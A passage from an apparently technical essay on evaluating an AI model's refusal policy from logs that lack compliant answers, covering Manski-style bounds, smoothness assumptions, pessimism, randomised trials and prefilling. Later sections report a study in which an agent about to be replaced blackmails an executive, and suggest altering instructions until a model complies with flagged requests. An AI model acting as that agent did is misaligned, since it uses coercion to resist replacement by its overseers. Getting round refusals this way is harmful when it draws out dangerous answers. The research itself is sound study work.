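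Another condition is that lenient versions answer most of the requests that strict ones answer, plus some more. Suppose one version answers only novelists, who make up 30 percent of flagged requests, and raises their scores by 0.2. A second version refuses the novelists but answers requests from other people that make up 60 percent of all flagged requests, and raises their scores by 0.1. Both versions average 0.06 above a policy of refusing everyone, so the formula gives an effect of zero, although every answer did some good. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues need only a weaker form of this condition, *average monotonicity*, under which more lenient decision-makers must, on average, be at least as likely to approve each case. The example violates even this weaker condition because the more lenient version refuses the novelists.

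Developers can check this condition more directly than a court can, because they can run every version of the model on the same stored request and see which ones answer. A judge asked to decide the same case again would remember it.

Even with all the conditions in place, the estimates need a lot of data. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each version handles 1,000 flagged requests, the effect of 0.1 has a margin of error of about 0.09. If a company had hundreds of slightly different versions, each version's refusal rate would also be a noisy estimate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that the standard method is then biased towards the misleading comparison of approved and rejected cases. Their solution is to leave each case out when calculating the leniency of the decision-maker who handled it.

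Together the three versions reduce the no-overlap region from 20 percent of all requests to 8 percent. The remaining 8 percent, which even the lenient version refuses, may well be the most dangerous requests, since complying did more harm than good on the last group that version answered. But this is an extrapolation from two groups to a third, in which none of the three versions has answered any requests.

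## Bounds on the value of an action that was never taken

The estimates for always complying differed only in what they substituted for the 2,000 missing scores. An analyst can instead leave those scores unknown and calculate the lowest and highest values the policy could have. The width of this range depends on how often the policy takes unlogged actions and on what the analyst assumes about those actions.

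### The worst case and the best case

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, write the value of a target policy as a sum of two parts:

V(π) = V_overlap + V_no-overlap

The first part comes from situations where the logging policy sometimes takes the action that the target policy chooses. The log identifies this part, and inverse propensity scoring can estimate it. The second part comes from the no-overlap region. The log contains no rewards from there, but it does show how often the target policy would take an unlogged action. If that share is s and every reward lies between ℓ and u, the second part must lie between ℓs and us, so

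V_overlap + ℓs ≤ V(π) ≤ V_overlap + us

The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990, and Susmann and colleagues note that James Robins derived them independently at about the same time.

The value of always complying lies between 0.56 and 0.76, because the overlap part is 0.56 and s is 0.2. These are the same two figures that IPS gave on different scales. No method can narrow the range without a further assumption. More records reduce only the sampling error, which is already below 0.01 at each end of the range if individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3.

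Even in the worst case, always complying beats always refusing, which scores 0.5, but this advantage comes entirely from ordinary requests. For flagged requests alone, complying could be anywhere from 0.5 worse to 0.5 better than refusing. Developers are more likely to be choosing between always complying and the cautious policy, which refuses only flagged requests. The cautious policy scores 0.66, exactly in the middle of the range for always complying, so the bounds don't determine which of the two is better.

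One policy can be known to be better than another even when the ranges of their possible values overlap. A policy that refuses ordinary requests and complies with flagged ones has a value between 0.4 and 0.6, while always complying has a value between 0.56 and 0.76. Always complying is better by 0.16 whatever the missing scores are, because both policies comply with flagged requests and the unknown scores for those requests cancel. Bounding the difference between two policies directly is therefore safer than comparing their separate ranges.

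### Bounds on an average effect

Susmann and colleagues do this for the average effect of an action, meaning the average outcome if everyone took it minus the average outcome if no one did. With outcomes between 0 and 1, the effect lies between

ψ(c) − P(e ≥ 1 − c) and ψ(c) + P(e ≤ c)

Here e is the logged probability of the action in a given case, c is a threshold the analyst chooses, and ψ(c) is the part of the effect from outcomes the log covers well enough. The width of the range is the share of cases with e at or below c, plus the share with e at or above 1 − c.

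When c is 0, only structural violations count. The assistant always refuses a fifth of requests and has some chance of refusing the rest, so the average effect of complying instead of refusing lies between 0.06 and 0.26. The width of this range equals the share of requests without overlap, and the whole range is above zero.

The range would be much wider if the log had omitted what the assistant's choices depended on. Compliant answers make up 40 percent of the log and average 0.7. If the other 60 percent of requests could differ in any way, complying with everything could be worth between 0.28 and 0.88. Refusing everything could likewise be worth between 0.30 and 0.70, so the effect could be anywhere from −0.42 to 0.58, a range of width 1. Manski's original bounds, which allow for hidden common causes, always have this width when outcomes run from 0 to 1, and they always include zero.

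A threshold above zero helps with practical violations. If the assistant complied with one flagged request in a thousand, the log would contain about two such answers, each with a weight of 1,000. Setting c at 0.01 discards them, which gives a range of width 0.2 but a much steadier estimate. Susmann and colleagues try many thresholds and report the narrowest interval, corrected for the search.

The main application is a study of 5,735 hospital patients. Within a day of admission, 2,184 of them had a right heart catheterisation, a procedure that measures pressure inside the heart. Doctors chose whom to treat, and some patients were almost certain to have the procedure or to go without it. A standard doubly robust estimate gave a 95 percent interval from −1 to 1, which covers every possible effect on survival. The bounds gave −0.10 to −0.03, so the procedure apparently reduced the chance of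 surviving 30 days by between 3 and 10 percentage points. The bounds were informative because the patients whose treatment was almost certain either way were a very small part of the sample.

The same comparison on six datasets gave these widths, which include sampling error:

| Effect | Interval from bounds | Standard interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job training on earnings | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Giving up smoking on weight | 0.02 | 0.02 |
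| Small classes on mathematics scores | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| Legislators' race on replying to an email | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Heart catheterisation on survival | 0.08 | 2.00 |
| Defendants' sex on being sent to prison | 0.06 | 2.00 |

In the legislators' data, where only 7 percent of the sample was Black, the no-overlap group was relatively large and the bounds did worse than the standard method. They can also do worse in small samples. In simulations with 100 cases, the standard interval detected a true effect of about 0.23 in 51 percent of samples and the bounds in 34 percent. But in samples of 1,000 that the researchers selected because they contained at least one extreme weight, the bounds detected the effect every time and the standard interval in 31 percent of samples.

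Susmann and colleagues say that in their experience the no-overlap group is often small. A small group can't change a population's average much, so the bounds are useful for questions about the whole population, but not for questions about the group itself. If the filter flagged only 1 percent of requests, the range for always complying would be 0.01 wide, but the effect on a flagged request could still be anything from −0.5 to 0.5.

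### When the worst outcome is much worse

So far the worst possible score has been 0. Suppose the reviewers instead give a score of −20 to any answer that helps someone carry out a serious attack. The lower bound for always complying becomes 0.56 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.44, and the upper bound stays at 0.76. Always complying is then no longer certain to beat always refusing, even though the log is the same.

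Cui and Li (2025) point out in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* that if outcomes have no limits, an average effect that includes the no-overlap region could be any number. They recommend estimating a different effect, which weights each case by e(1 − e). An ordinary request then has a weight of ¼ and a flagged one a weight of 0, so the weighted effect of complying is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. This answer is precise but covers only ordinary requests. Susmann and colleagues object that such methods abandon the original question. The objection seems right for an assistant that refuses flagged requests, since those are the requests developers want to know about.

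*Sensitivity analysis* keeps the original question and calculates how extreme the missing outcomes would have to be to change the answer. Always complying beats always refusing if complying with flagged requests scores above −0.3 on average, and beats the cautious policy if it scores above 0.5. Suppose an answer to a flagged request scores −20 if it contributes to an attack and 0.7 otherwise. Always complying then beats always refusing if fewer than about one answer in 20 contributes to an attack, and beats the cautious policy if fewer than about one in 100 does. Experts on misuse may have evidence about how often answers contribute to attacks, even though the log has none.

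Jerome Cornfield and colleagues argued this way in 1959, when they considered whether some unmeasured trait might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. They showed that the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which seemed unlikely.

Susmann and colleagues extend their bounds in the same way, replacing the limits of 0 and 1 with any the analyst can defend. If experts are confident that complying with flagged requests would average between 0.2 and 0.6, always complying is worth between 0.60 and 0.68, a narrower range that still includes 0.66.

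### Evidence from less severe requests

Ordinary requests may be informative about flagged ones if both lie on a common scale. Suppose the suspicion scores from the earlier example, spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a cut-off at 0.8, now measure severity x. Suppose also that complying with an ordinary request scores 0.8 − 0.25x. This score falls more slowly with severity than before, but its average over ordinary requests is still 0.7. At the cut-off, complying scores 0.6.

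If we assume that outcomes never improve as severity rises, complying with a flagged request scores at most 0.6, and always complying is worth between 0.56 and 0.68. The lower bound is unchanged because outcomes may still drop sharply just past the cut-off. Always complying could therefore beat the cautious policy by at most 0.02, or fall short of it by as much as 0.10. Khan and colleagues suggest this kind of assumption for medical risk scores. The assumption would be wrong for an oversensitive filter that gives its highest scores to nurses asking about overdoses.

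We can also assume a limit on how fast the average outcome changes. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant L if its value changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Flagged requests are on average 0.1 above the cut-off. If L is 1, the average outcome of complying with them is therefore between 0.5 and 0.7, and always complying has a value between 0.66 and 0.70. If L is 2, always complying has a value between 0.64 and 0.72.

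| Assumption | Average score for complying with flagged requests | Value of always complying | Compared with the cautious policy (0.66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.56 to 0.76 | Undetermined |
| Scores from −20 to 1 | −20 to 1 | −3.44 to 0.76 | Undetermined |
| Scores from 0 to 1, never improving with severity | 0 to 0.6 | 0.56 to 0.68 | Undetermined |
| L = 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.64 to 0.72 | Undetermined |
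| L = 1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.66 to 0.70 | At least as good |
| L = 1, never improving with severity | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.66 to 0.68 | At least as good |

The comparison with the cautious policy depends on whether L is above or below 1. Without further assumptions, the comparison with always refusing depends on the worst possible score, but under either smoothness assumption complying is better, even if scores can go as low as −20. If L is 1, the average score at the highest severity is at least 0.4.

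The smoothness assumption therefore replaces the earlier limit on harm by assuming that disasters are rare. When L is 1, the average score at a severity of 0.9 must be at least 0.5. If answers at that severity score either 0.6 or −20, no more than about one in 200 can score −20. Someone who thinks requests become truly dangerous at the filter's cut-off has no reason to accept that disasters are so rare.

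### The smoothness constant

With more than one feature, Khan and colleagues calculate the bounds as follows. Let μ(x′) be the average outcome of the action at a point x′ in the overlap region, and d(x, x′) the distance from there to an unlogged case x. The lower and upper limits at x are

max over x′ of [μ(x′) − L·d(x, x′)] and min over x′ of [μ(x′) + L·d(x, x′)]

Each logged point limits the action's value at x, and the tightest limits set the range. If rewards also have known limits, the formula cuts the range off at those limits. Averaging these bounds over the cases where the action was never logged, weighted by how often the target policy takes the action in each, gives the bounds on the missing part of the policy's value.

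Khan and colleagues prove that the limits on each unlogged case can be computed directly from the logged cases, without solving for all the unlogged cases at once. A limit that passes through another unlogged case is never tighter than the direct one, because the indirect route is never shorter. For n cases, the formula needs on the order of n² operations, while a general solver could need n⁵. The formula doesn't generally work when the analyst also assumes that outcomes never improve with severity, though with a single feature, as here, the combined range is easy to find by hand.

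The bounds can still require a lot of data, because μ has to be estimated at the particular points that set them. Khan and colleagues show that with n records and d features, the squared error in the worst case falls no faster than n^(−2/(d+2)). At that rate, halving the typical error takes about 8 times as many records with one feature and about 1,000 times as many with eight.

#### An experiment with a known answer

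To test the method, they used a dataset that sorts yeast proteins into classes by eight measured features. They kept the four most common classes, which left 1,299 proteins. An action was a guess at the class, and a correct guess earned 1. The target policy guessed according to probabilities from a fitted model. The logging policy used the same probabilities but set any below 0.05 to zero. For each sample size, they drew 10,000 samples and counted how often the range, with a margin of 0.01 at each end, contained the true value:

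| L | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No limit | 75% | 96% | 99% |

The bottom row assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is true by construction. Its coverage starts at 75 percent because of sampling error in the overlap part. With L at 1 or 2, coverage falls sharply as the data grow, because the fitted outcomes change faster than L allows even among logged cases. No function then satisfies the assumption, so the method gives no range.

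Larger constants are not ruled out, but they assume less. With L at 5, the expected rewards of two proteins that differ by 0.2 on a single feature could differ by 1, the full range, so knowing one places no limit on the other. High coverage is therefore easier to achieve with larger constants.

Khan and colleagues also compared their ranges with those from an earlier method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which was designed to choose policies rather than evaluate them. In a version of the experiment that reduced each feature to high or low, the earlier method's ranges were 43 to 58 percent wider.

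#### What the log can rule out

The log gives a lower limit on L. On ordinary requests, the assistant's score for complying falls by 0.25 per unit of severity, so L must be at least 0.25. But the log can't show how large L needs to be, because outcomes may change much faster in the no-overlap region, as in the outcome model with a sudden drop. Even the lower limit depends on the fitted model, since a jagged model of the same data will have steeper steps.

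Khan and colleagues therefore advise against committing to one value of L. They suggest deciding what a policy has to achieve, then working out how smooth outcomes must be to guarantee it. They illustrate this with 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page, for which Yahoo had chosen the featured article at random. They simulated a restricted logging policy that never showed certain articles to users who seemed unlikely to click, then evaluated four policies with looser restrictions. One would certainly reach a click rate of 4.5 percent if L was at most 0.5. With L at 1, the ranges for the four policies were 74 to 92 percent narrower than the worst-case ranges.

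For the assistant, always complying is guaranteed to be at least as good as the cautious policy if L is at most 1. This guarantee could fail only if outcomes changed more than four times as fast among flagged requests as among ordinary ones. Whether that is plausible depends on what the filter detects.

The constant also depends on how the filter measures distance. If its designers stretched the scale so that flagged requests ran from 0.8 to 1.8, the constant over that range would be smaller for the same outcomes. Measuring distance between texts is harder still. A question about storing two chemicals safely and one about combining them may share nearly all their words, but the answers could differ greatly in harm. Khan and colleagues warn that most points are far apart in spaces with very many dimensions, which makes the bounds loose, and that outcomes may jump between categories.

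### Assumptions that restore a single value

Stronger assumptions can shrink the range to a single value. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this. Roughly, the assumptions must not allow two worlds that generate the same log but have different average outcomes. Assumptions that allow both advertising worlds, D and D′, fail this condition, so an analyst has to exclude one of them by restricting which distributions of outcomes are possible.

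Cai and colleagues consider, among other cases, a deterministic rule with a cut-off, as in the filter. They say previous work could identify the average effect on everyone only under strong assumptions of linearity, so researchers mostly settled for the effect near the cut-off. They prove that the average effect on everyone can be identified if the average outcome is a polynomial function of the recorded features. Two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so average outcomes on one side of the cut-off determine those on the other.

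If the score for complying is a polynomial in severity x, unlimited data on ordinary requests show that it is 0.8 − 0.25x, and the same formula must hold for flagged requests. Complying with flagged requests then scores 0.575 on average, so always complying is worth exactly 0.675, which is 0.015 more than the cautious policy. The assumption itself rules out a sudden drop at severity 0.8, because a polynomial that is a straight line over an interval is the same straight line everywhere.

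With limited data, the result is fragile unless the polynomial is simple. A polynomial of degree ten can stay within 0.0001 of the line on every ordinary request and still be 0.76 away from it at a severity of 1. No one could distinguish the two from a realistic log, so Cai and colleagues need a stronger version of their condition for finite samples. Even then, their guarantee requires a number of records that grows as 1/ε⁴ for an error of ε, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many records.

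### Choosing a policy from a range

Developers may have to choose a policy before they can narrow the range. One rule, which computer scientists call *pessimism*, is to pick the policy with the highest lower bound. With scores from 0 to 1, the cautious policy has a value of 0.66 and always complying has a value between 0.56 and 0.76, so this rule selects the cautious policy. An optimistic rule picks the policy with the highest upper bound, so it selects always complying.

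A third rule minimises the largest possible *regret*, the shortfall from whichever of the two policies turns out to be better. Each policy has a maximum regret of 0.10, so the rule ranks them equally, but a mixture of the two has a lower maximum. Suppose the assistant complies with a randomly chosen share q of flagged requests. If complying is at most b better and at most a worse than refusing, the largest regret per flagged request is the greater of b(1 − q) and aq. This maximum is smallest when the two are equal, at q = b/(a + b). With a and b both 0.5, the assistant should comply with half of flagged requests, which limits its regret to 0.05 per request overall.

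| Possible average for complying with flagged requests | Highest lower bound | Highest upper bound | Smallest maximum regret | Maximum regret per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Refuse all | Comply with all | Comply with 50% | 0.050 |
| −20 to 1 | Refuse all | Comply with all | Comply with 2.4% | 0.098 |
| 0 to 0.6 | Refuse all | Comply with all | Comply with 17% | 0.017 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Refuse all | Comply with all | Comply with 75% | 0.015 |
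| 0.5 to 0.7 | Tie | Comply with all | Comply with all | 0 |

The first two rules each use only one end of the range, so each gives the same choice in all of the first four rows, although the evidence differs a great deal between them. The regret rule uses both ends, but it treats a lost benefit as equal to a harm of the same size, and many people wouldn't. In the second row, it has the assistant comply with about 48 of the 2,000 flagged requests, even though every one of them might score −20.

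The lower-bound rule is less rigid if the assistant can use a different cut-off. With L = 1, complying is sure to score at least 0.5 for severities up to 0.9. Moving the cut-off to 0.9 guarantees an average score of at least 0.665, slightly more than the cautious policy's 0.66.

### Pessimism and sampling error

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, by Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, supports the case for pessimism by showing how an algorithm can fail if it picks the action with the best recorded average. An action with few records can have a high average by luck. For any log of at least 500 records, there is a two-action problem in which this method's expected reward is nearly 0.3 below that of the best action. The paper's remedy is to subtract a penalty from each action's average that shrinks as the action's record grows.

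Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, apply the idea to whole policies. Their algorithm picks the policy π̂ with the highest value of V̂(π) − R(π), where V̂ is the estimated value and R is a margin of error that depends on the policy. If every estimate is within its margin, then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − R(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2R(π*)

where π* is the best policy. The first and last steps hold because the estimates are within their margins, and the middle one because π̂ has the highest lower limit. The shortfall is therefore at most twice the margin for the best policy. It doesn't matter how poorly the log covers the others, whereas earlier guarantees required good coverage of every policy under consideration. Jin and colleagues also prove that, for a log from a fixed policy, no method can have a substantially better worst-case guarantee.

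This guarantee is useful only if the log covers the best policy, or one nearly as good. When the logging policy gives a policy's action zero probability in any recorded case, Jin and colleagues set that policy's estimated value to minus infinity. Their method therefore cannot choose the policy of always complying, even with a worst-case value of 0.56. If that policy is the best one, the theorem gives no useful limit on how much the assistant loses by refusing.

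### How an action stays untried

Suppose the assistant retrains every week on its accumulated log and always follows the lower-bound rule. The first log has no compliant answers to flagged requests, so the worst case for complying is 0, and the assistant refuses. The next log therefore has no compliant answers either. Refusing can't score below 0 on this scale, so no record of refusals could make complying look better.

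With penalties of the kind Rashidinejad and colleagues use, the gap remains large. Their algorithm gives an untried action an average of 0 and subtracts the penalty for an action tried once. After 10,000 requests, the penalty is about 3.4 for refusing a flagged request and 150 for complying. After a million, the penalty for refusing has fallen to 0.4, but the one for complying has risen to 178, because the formula uses a higher confidence level as the log grows. These constants are designed for proofs, and a practical system would use smaller ones. As the penalties get larger relative to the rewards, the rule increasingly picks whichever action is most common in the log.

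If complying with flagged requests is worth 0.7, the assistant loses 0.04 per request every week by refusing, and its log contains no evidence of the loss. An optimistic assistant would comply in the first week. If complying turned out to be worth only 0.3, it would also lose 0.04 per request that week, but it would have 2,000 scores to learn from and would go back to refusing. The regret rule would also produce evidence, because the assistant would comply with about 1,000 flagged requests in the first week. But the argument for trying the action assumes that the developers can tolerate the worst outcome. If complying were worth −20 on average, the optimistic assistant would lose 4.1 per request in its first week, and some of the harm might be permanent.

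A smoothness assumption can let even a pessimistic assistant learn gradually. With L = 1, it moves the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9 in the first week. If the scores keep following the same line, it finds that complying is worth 0.575 at the new cut-off, which justifies moving the cut-off to 0.975. A week later, it can comply with everything. If the score instead drops to 0.1 just past 0.8, the first move gives bad answers to about 1,000 requests and loses 0.04 per request that week. The log would then show the drop, but a trial on a small random sample could have found it with a much smaller loss.

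## Producing the missing evidence: randomised, forced and simulated actions

Developers can also test what happens when the assistant complies with some flagged requests. In the simplest trial, it complies with each one with a small fixed probability, and reviewers score the results. Because the developers know this probability and it is above zero, inverse propensity scoring is right on average again. The requests have to be chosen at random because staff would probably pick the harmless-looking ones, which would make the average score too high.

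### How many trials it takes

For n independent scores with a standard deviation of σ, the 95 percent margin of error of their average is about 1.96σ/√n, so a margin of h requires n = (1.96σ/h)² trials. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, which occurs when half of them are 0 and half are 1, so a margin of 0.05 requires at most about 384 trials. If the assistant complies with 1 percent of flagged requests, it has to receive about 38,400 of them to produce 384 trials, or 192,000 requests in all.

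| Scores for complying with flagged requests | Trials | Requests in total | Weeks at 10,000 requests a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are 0 and half are 1 (the worst case) | 384 | 192,000 | 19 |
| Standard deviation of 0.3 | 138 | 69,000 | 7 |
| One in 100 is −20, the rest are 0.7 | 6,500 | 3.3 million | 326 |

In the first two rows, the trial would narrow the range for always complying from 0.20 to about 0.02, because flagged requests are only a fifth of the total. Rare disasters make an average much harder to estimate. The trial in the last row would also include about 65 answers that contributed to attacks.

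Complying more often shortens the trial but doesn't reduce the number of times the assistant must comply. If complying is really worth 0.3, each instance loses 0.2 compared with refusing. The 384 instances then lose about 77 points, whether they take 19 weeks or, with the assistant complying every time, less than two days. If complying is really worth 0.7, the slow trial forgoes about 400 points a week because the assistant still refuses nearly everyone, or some 7,600 over the 19 weeks. On these numbers, the slow trial risks the larger loss. Its advantage is that reviewers can stop it after a few bad results, which matters when the harm is serious or takes time to appear.

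The average can also hide differences between nurses and attackers. Achieving a 0.05 margin of error in each of ten severity bands takes up to 3,840 trials in total.

### Randomising in a working service

*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes how planned randomisation was added to Microsoft's support chatbot. The bot decides whether to start a solution, ask a clarifying question or give up. For each decision, the system logs the context, the action, the action's probability and the user's response, such as whether the solution helped. The policy stays fixed between scheduled updates.

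At first they used *ε-greedy* exploration, which takes the preferred action most of the time but, with probability ε, picks at random from all of them. With 20 actions and ε at 0.1, each of the other actions has a probability of only 0.005. If a new policy picks the old favourite half the time and some other action the rest of the time, its weights are about 1.1 in the first case and 200 in the second. The *effective sample size* measures how much information survives such uneven weights:

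n_e = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size here is about a hundredth of the number of records. The team got much steadier estimates by ranking the actions with a rough score and exploring the plausible ones more. Keeping new policies close to the old one also raised the effective sample size, by as much as five times, with little effect on the average reward. Keeping policies close wouldn't help with refusals, since a policy close to one that always refuses will refuse too.

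The effective sample size can be misleading when an action is missing from the log. For estimating the value of always complying, the assistant's original log of 10,000 requests has an effective sample size of 4,000, because every compliant answer has a weight of 2. If the assistant had complied with 1 percent of flagged requests, about 20 answers would have a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would drop to about 460. The second log is still better, because the first has no evidence about complying with flagged requests. The average weight does distinguish the two logs, since it is 0.8 in the first and about 1 in the second.

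Microsoft's bot also has rules that exploration may never break, such as respecting a user's request for a human agent. But Karampatziakis and colleagues reviewed the system's older rules and found that most were only developers' assumptions, such as a preference for scripted dialogues over support articles. They opened these to testing. An AI developer could sort refusals the same way, keeping those about weapons as fixed rules and treating the suspicion filter's cut-off as an assumption to test.

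If a rule overrides the policy after it has chosen, the true probability of the final action is hard to recover. The redesigned bot applies the rules first, so the policy chooses only among permitted actions. The system also logs the forbidden ones.

Users can interfere with a trial too. Someone who gets a refusal might resend the request until a draw goes their way. The support bot bases its random draws on the user's identifier and the query, so a repeated question gets the same result. (This once went wrong when the identifier started arriving empty for much of the data.)

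### Running trials only where the log is empty

The old log already shows that complying with ordinary requests scores 0.7. If the assistant spread its trials evenly over all requests, four-fifths of the trials would fall on ordinary requests and only confirm this, so it would need 1,920 trials to get 384 on flagged requests.

*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposes algorithms that avoid such repetition. They assume that each action's reward is a linear function of the context, with separate coefficients for each action. For actions with plenty of records, the algorithm uses fixed coefficients estimated from the log. For the others, it keeps a range of plausible coefficients and uses the most favourable, so an untested action looks good until trials show otherwise. Each round, it selects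 the action that looks best but runs a trial only if that action is poorly covered. A second version also skips the trial if the action doesn't look better than what a policy limited to logged actions could earn.

Suppose there are K actions, L of them well covered, and the algorithm runs T′ trials in T rounds. Its regret then grows no faster than

εS(T − T′) + √((K − L)T′)

apart from constants and logarithms. Here ε is the error in the coefficients from the log, and S limits the size of the contexts. The first part is the cost of relying on the log, and the second is the cost of learning about the remaining actions. An algorithm that ignores the log has regret of order √(KT).

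In a simulation with 20 actions, 12 of them well covered, the second version ran about a fifth as many trials as an algorithm that ignored the log. However, the simulation supplied nearly correct coefficients for those 12 actions instead of estimating them from records. On three real classification datasets, the second version still had the lowest error, but the first did only about as well as the algorithm that ignored the log, because there were too few records to estimate the coefficients well.

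These algorithms count coverage by action instead of by situation, which would be a serious mistake for the assistant. Its log has about 4,000 compliant answers, so the algorithm would treat complying as well covered. It would extend the line fitted to ordinary requests to cover flagged ones, and never run a trial on them. To prevent this, developers would have to define complying with a flagged request as a separate action.

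The trial results can also correct a reward model. In *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms*, London and Joachims study evaluation when new actions, such as songs or films, become available after logging ends. They prove that the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the reward model's average error on the new actions, weighted by how often the target policy takes them. If the model predicts 0.6 for complying with flagged requests, the bias is 0.2(0.6 − m), where m is the true average reward. A trial that measures m to within 0.05 lets the analyst reduce this bias to about 0.01.

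London and Joachims also suggest reweighting the old log to resemble the cases the new policy would produce. This helps only if one model can predict rewards well for both old and new actions, which the old log can't show.

### Forcing an action

Developers can write the beginning of a language model's answer themselves instead of waiting for the model to choose an action. The model then continues from the supplied text. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of finding hidden behaviour in models, includes this technique, called *prefilling*. Experimenters can also supply whole steps. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tests models that have not been trained as agents by giving them the first few steps of another model's work on the task. The researchers check that these steps don't reveal the solution, and use the same ones for every model.

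For a flagged request, a developer could start the model's answer with "Here is how" and have reviewers score the result without sending it to the user. The developer would learn what a compliant answer contains, but would have to guess what the user would have done with it.

A single forced action also differs from a policy that would choose that action. Forcing one compliant answer measures the value of complying once and then following the current policy, which goes straight back to refusing. Suppose every user sends one follow-up, and reviewers score the whole conversation:

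| First request | Follow-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | 0.5 |
| Comply (forced) | Refuse | 0.3 |
| Comply | Comply | 0.8 |

In this case, forcing only the first answer is more misleading than forcing none, because it makes complying look 0.2 worse than refusing, although a policy of complying throughout would be 0.3 better. The error could equally go the other way if the second answer were the harmful one. To evaluate the new policy, the experimenter has to force its action at every step where it differs from the current policy.

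Even then, the requests come from people who expected a refusal. If the assistant openly complied, different people would use it. Suppose answering today's flagged requests would score 0.6 on average, and the new policy attracted an equal number of requests from people with worse intentions, where answering would score 0.1. The overall average would be 0.35, so the policy would do worse than refusing even though the trial had measured today's requests correctly.

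### Whether a supplied step works like the model's own

Forcing an action is informative only if the model continues from the supplied step much as it would from one of its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. Then they inserted text arguing for the opposite answer in the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply or as a complete earlier reply. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference 48.6 percent of the time when the text was in its reasoning.

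Claude Opus 4.5 identified about 35 percent of these insertions when the researchers asked it afterwards whether someone else had written part of its output, and it never flagged untouched text. Across all the models, detecting an insertion was almost unrelated to reverting from it, with a correlation of 0.08. An unfamiliar style mostly affected detection, while an unfamiliar preference mostly affected reverting. Models asked only to continue a conversation almost never mentioned that someone else had written a turn, so a smooth continuation is weak evidence that the model took the inserted step as its own.

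In longer transcripts, models judged authorship partly by irrelevant cues. On software tasks, for example, GPT-5.2 was more likely to label successful transcripts as its own. In another case, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own.

A model trained to refuse may revert more readily than one that prefers indie games. Suppose it goes back to refusing in half of the forced answers. If those answers score 0.5 and the rest score 0.1, the average is 0.3, which overstates the value of complying. The formula for strict and lenient patent examiners can correct this. Forcing lowers the average score from 0.5 to 0.3 and raises the compliance rate by 0.5, so the effect of complying is −0.2/0.5 = −0.4. Adding that to the refusal score of 0.5 gives the correct score of 0.1. The correction assumes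 that the supplied words affect the score only by making the model comply. It fails if, for instance, an answer reveals the dangerous information before turning into a refusal.

Another option is to sample the model repeatedly at the same point and keep the continuations in which it takes the desired step by itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with inserting text from outside. In one of its fictional scenarios, an AI agent that is about to be replaced can blackmail the executive responsible. Inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or similar thoughts into the agent's reasoning had close to zero effect on the rate of blackmail. The effects were much larger when the model produced such sentences itself at that point, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail completely.

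The researchers also checked whether each sentence changed the plan in the text immediately around it, in this scenario and in one about whistleblowing:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| The researchers | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
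| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Same model, same point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

These differences are smaller, and they are slight for changes of plan in the blackmail scenario. Sentences from outside evidently redirected the reasoning for a moment, but the model often returned to its earlier course, so an experimenter who looked only at the next few lines would overestimate how well the forced step had worked.

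Resampling works only if the model sometimes takes the step, which is the positivity condition again. If the assistant complies with flagged requests 2.2 percent of the time, a developer needs about 45 samples for each compliant answer. If it complies one time in a million, the developer needs about a million samples. If the probability is zero, the developer has to supply the step, and the continuation is then presumably least like anything the model would do unprompted.

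Moving a longer run of steps into a new context may work better than moving a single sentence. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, then moved the first part of its reasoning to the same question without the hint. In general, the more of the reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and it didn't immediately backtrack. Developers could try something similar with refusals by changing the instructions until the model starts to comply, then restoring the original instructions and letting it continue.

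*Thought Anchors* (2025) found that when a model replaces a deleted sentence, the new one often means much the same, especially if the context leaves little choice about what comes next. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the idea stays out of the rest of the transcript, and measure the effect only in those transcripts. This selects transcripts by what happened after the deletion, so part of the measured effect may be due to whatever kept the idea from coming back.

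### Harm that cannot be undone

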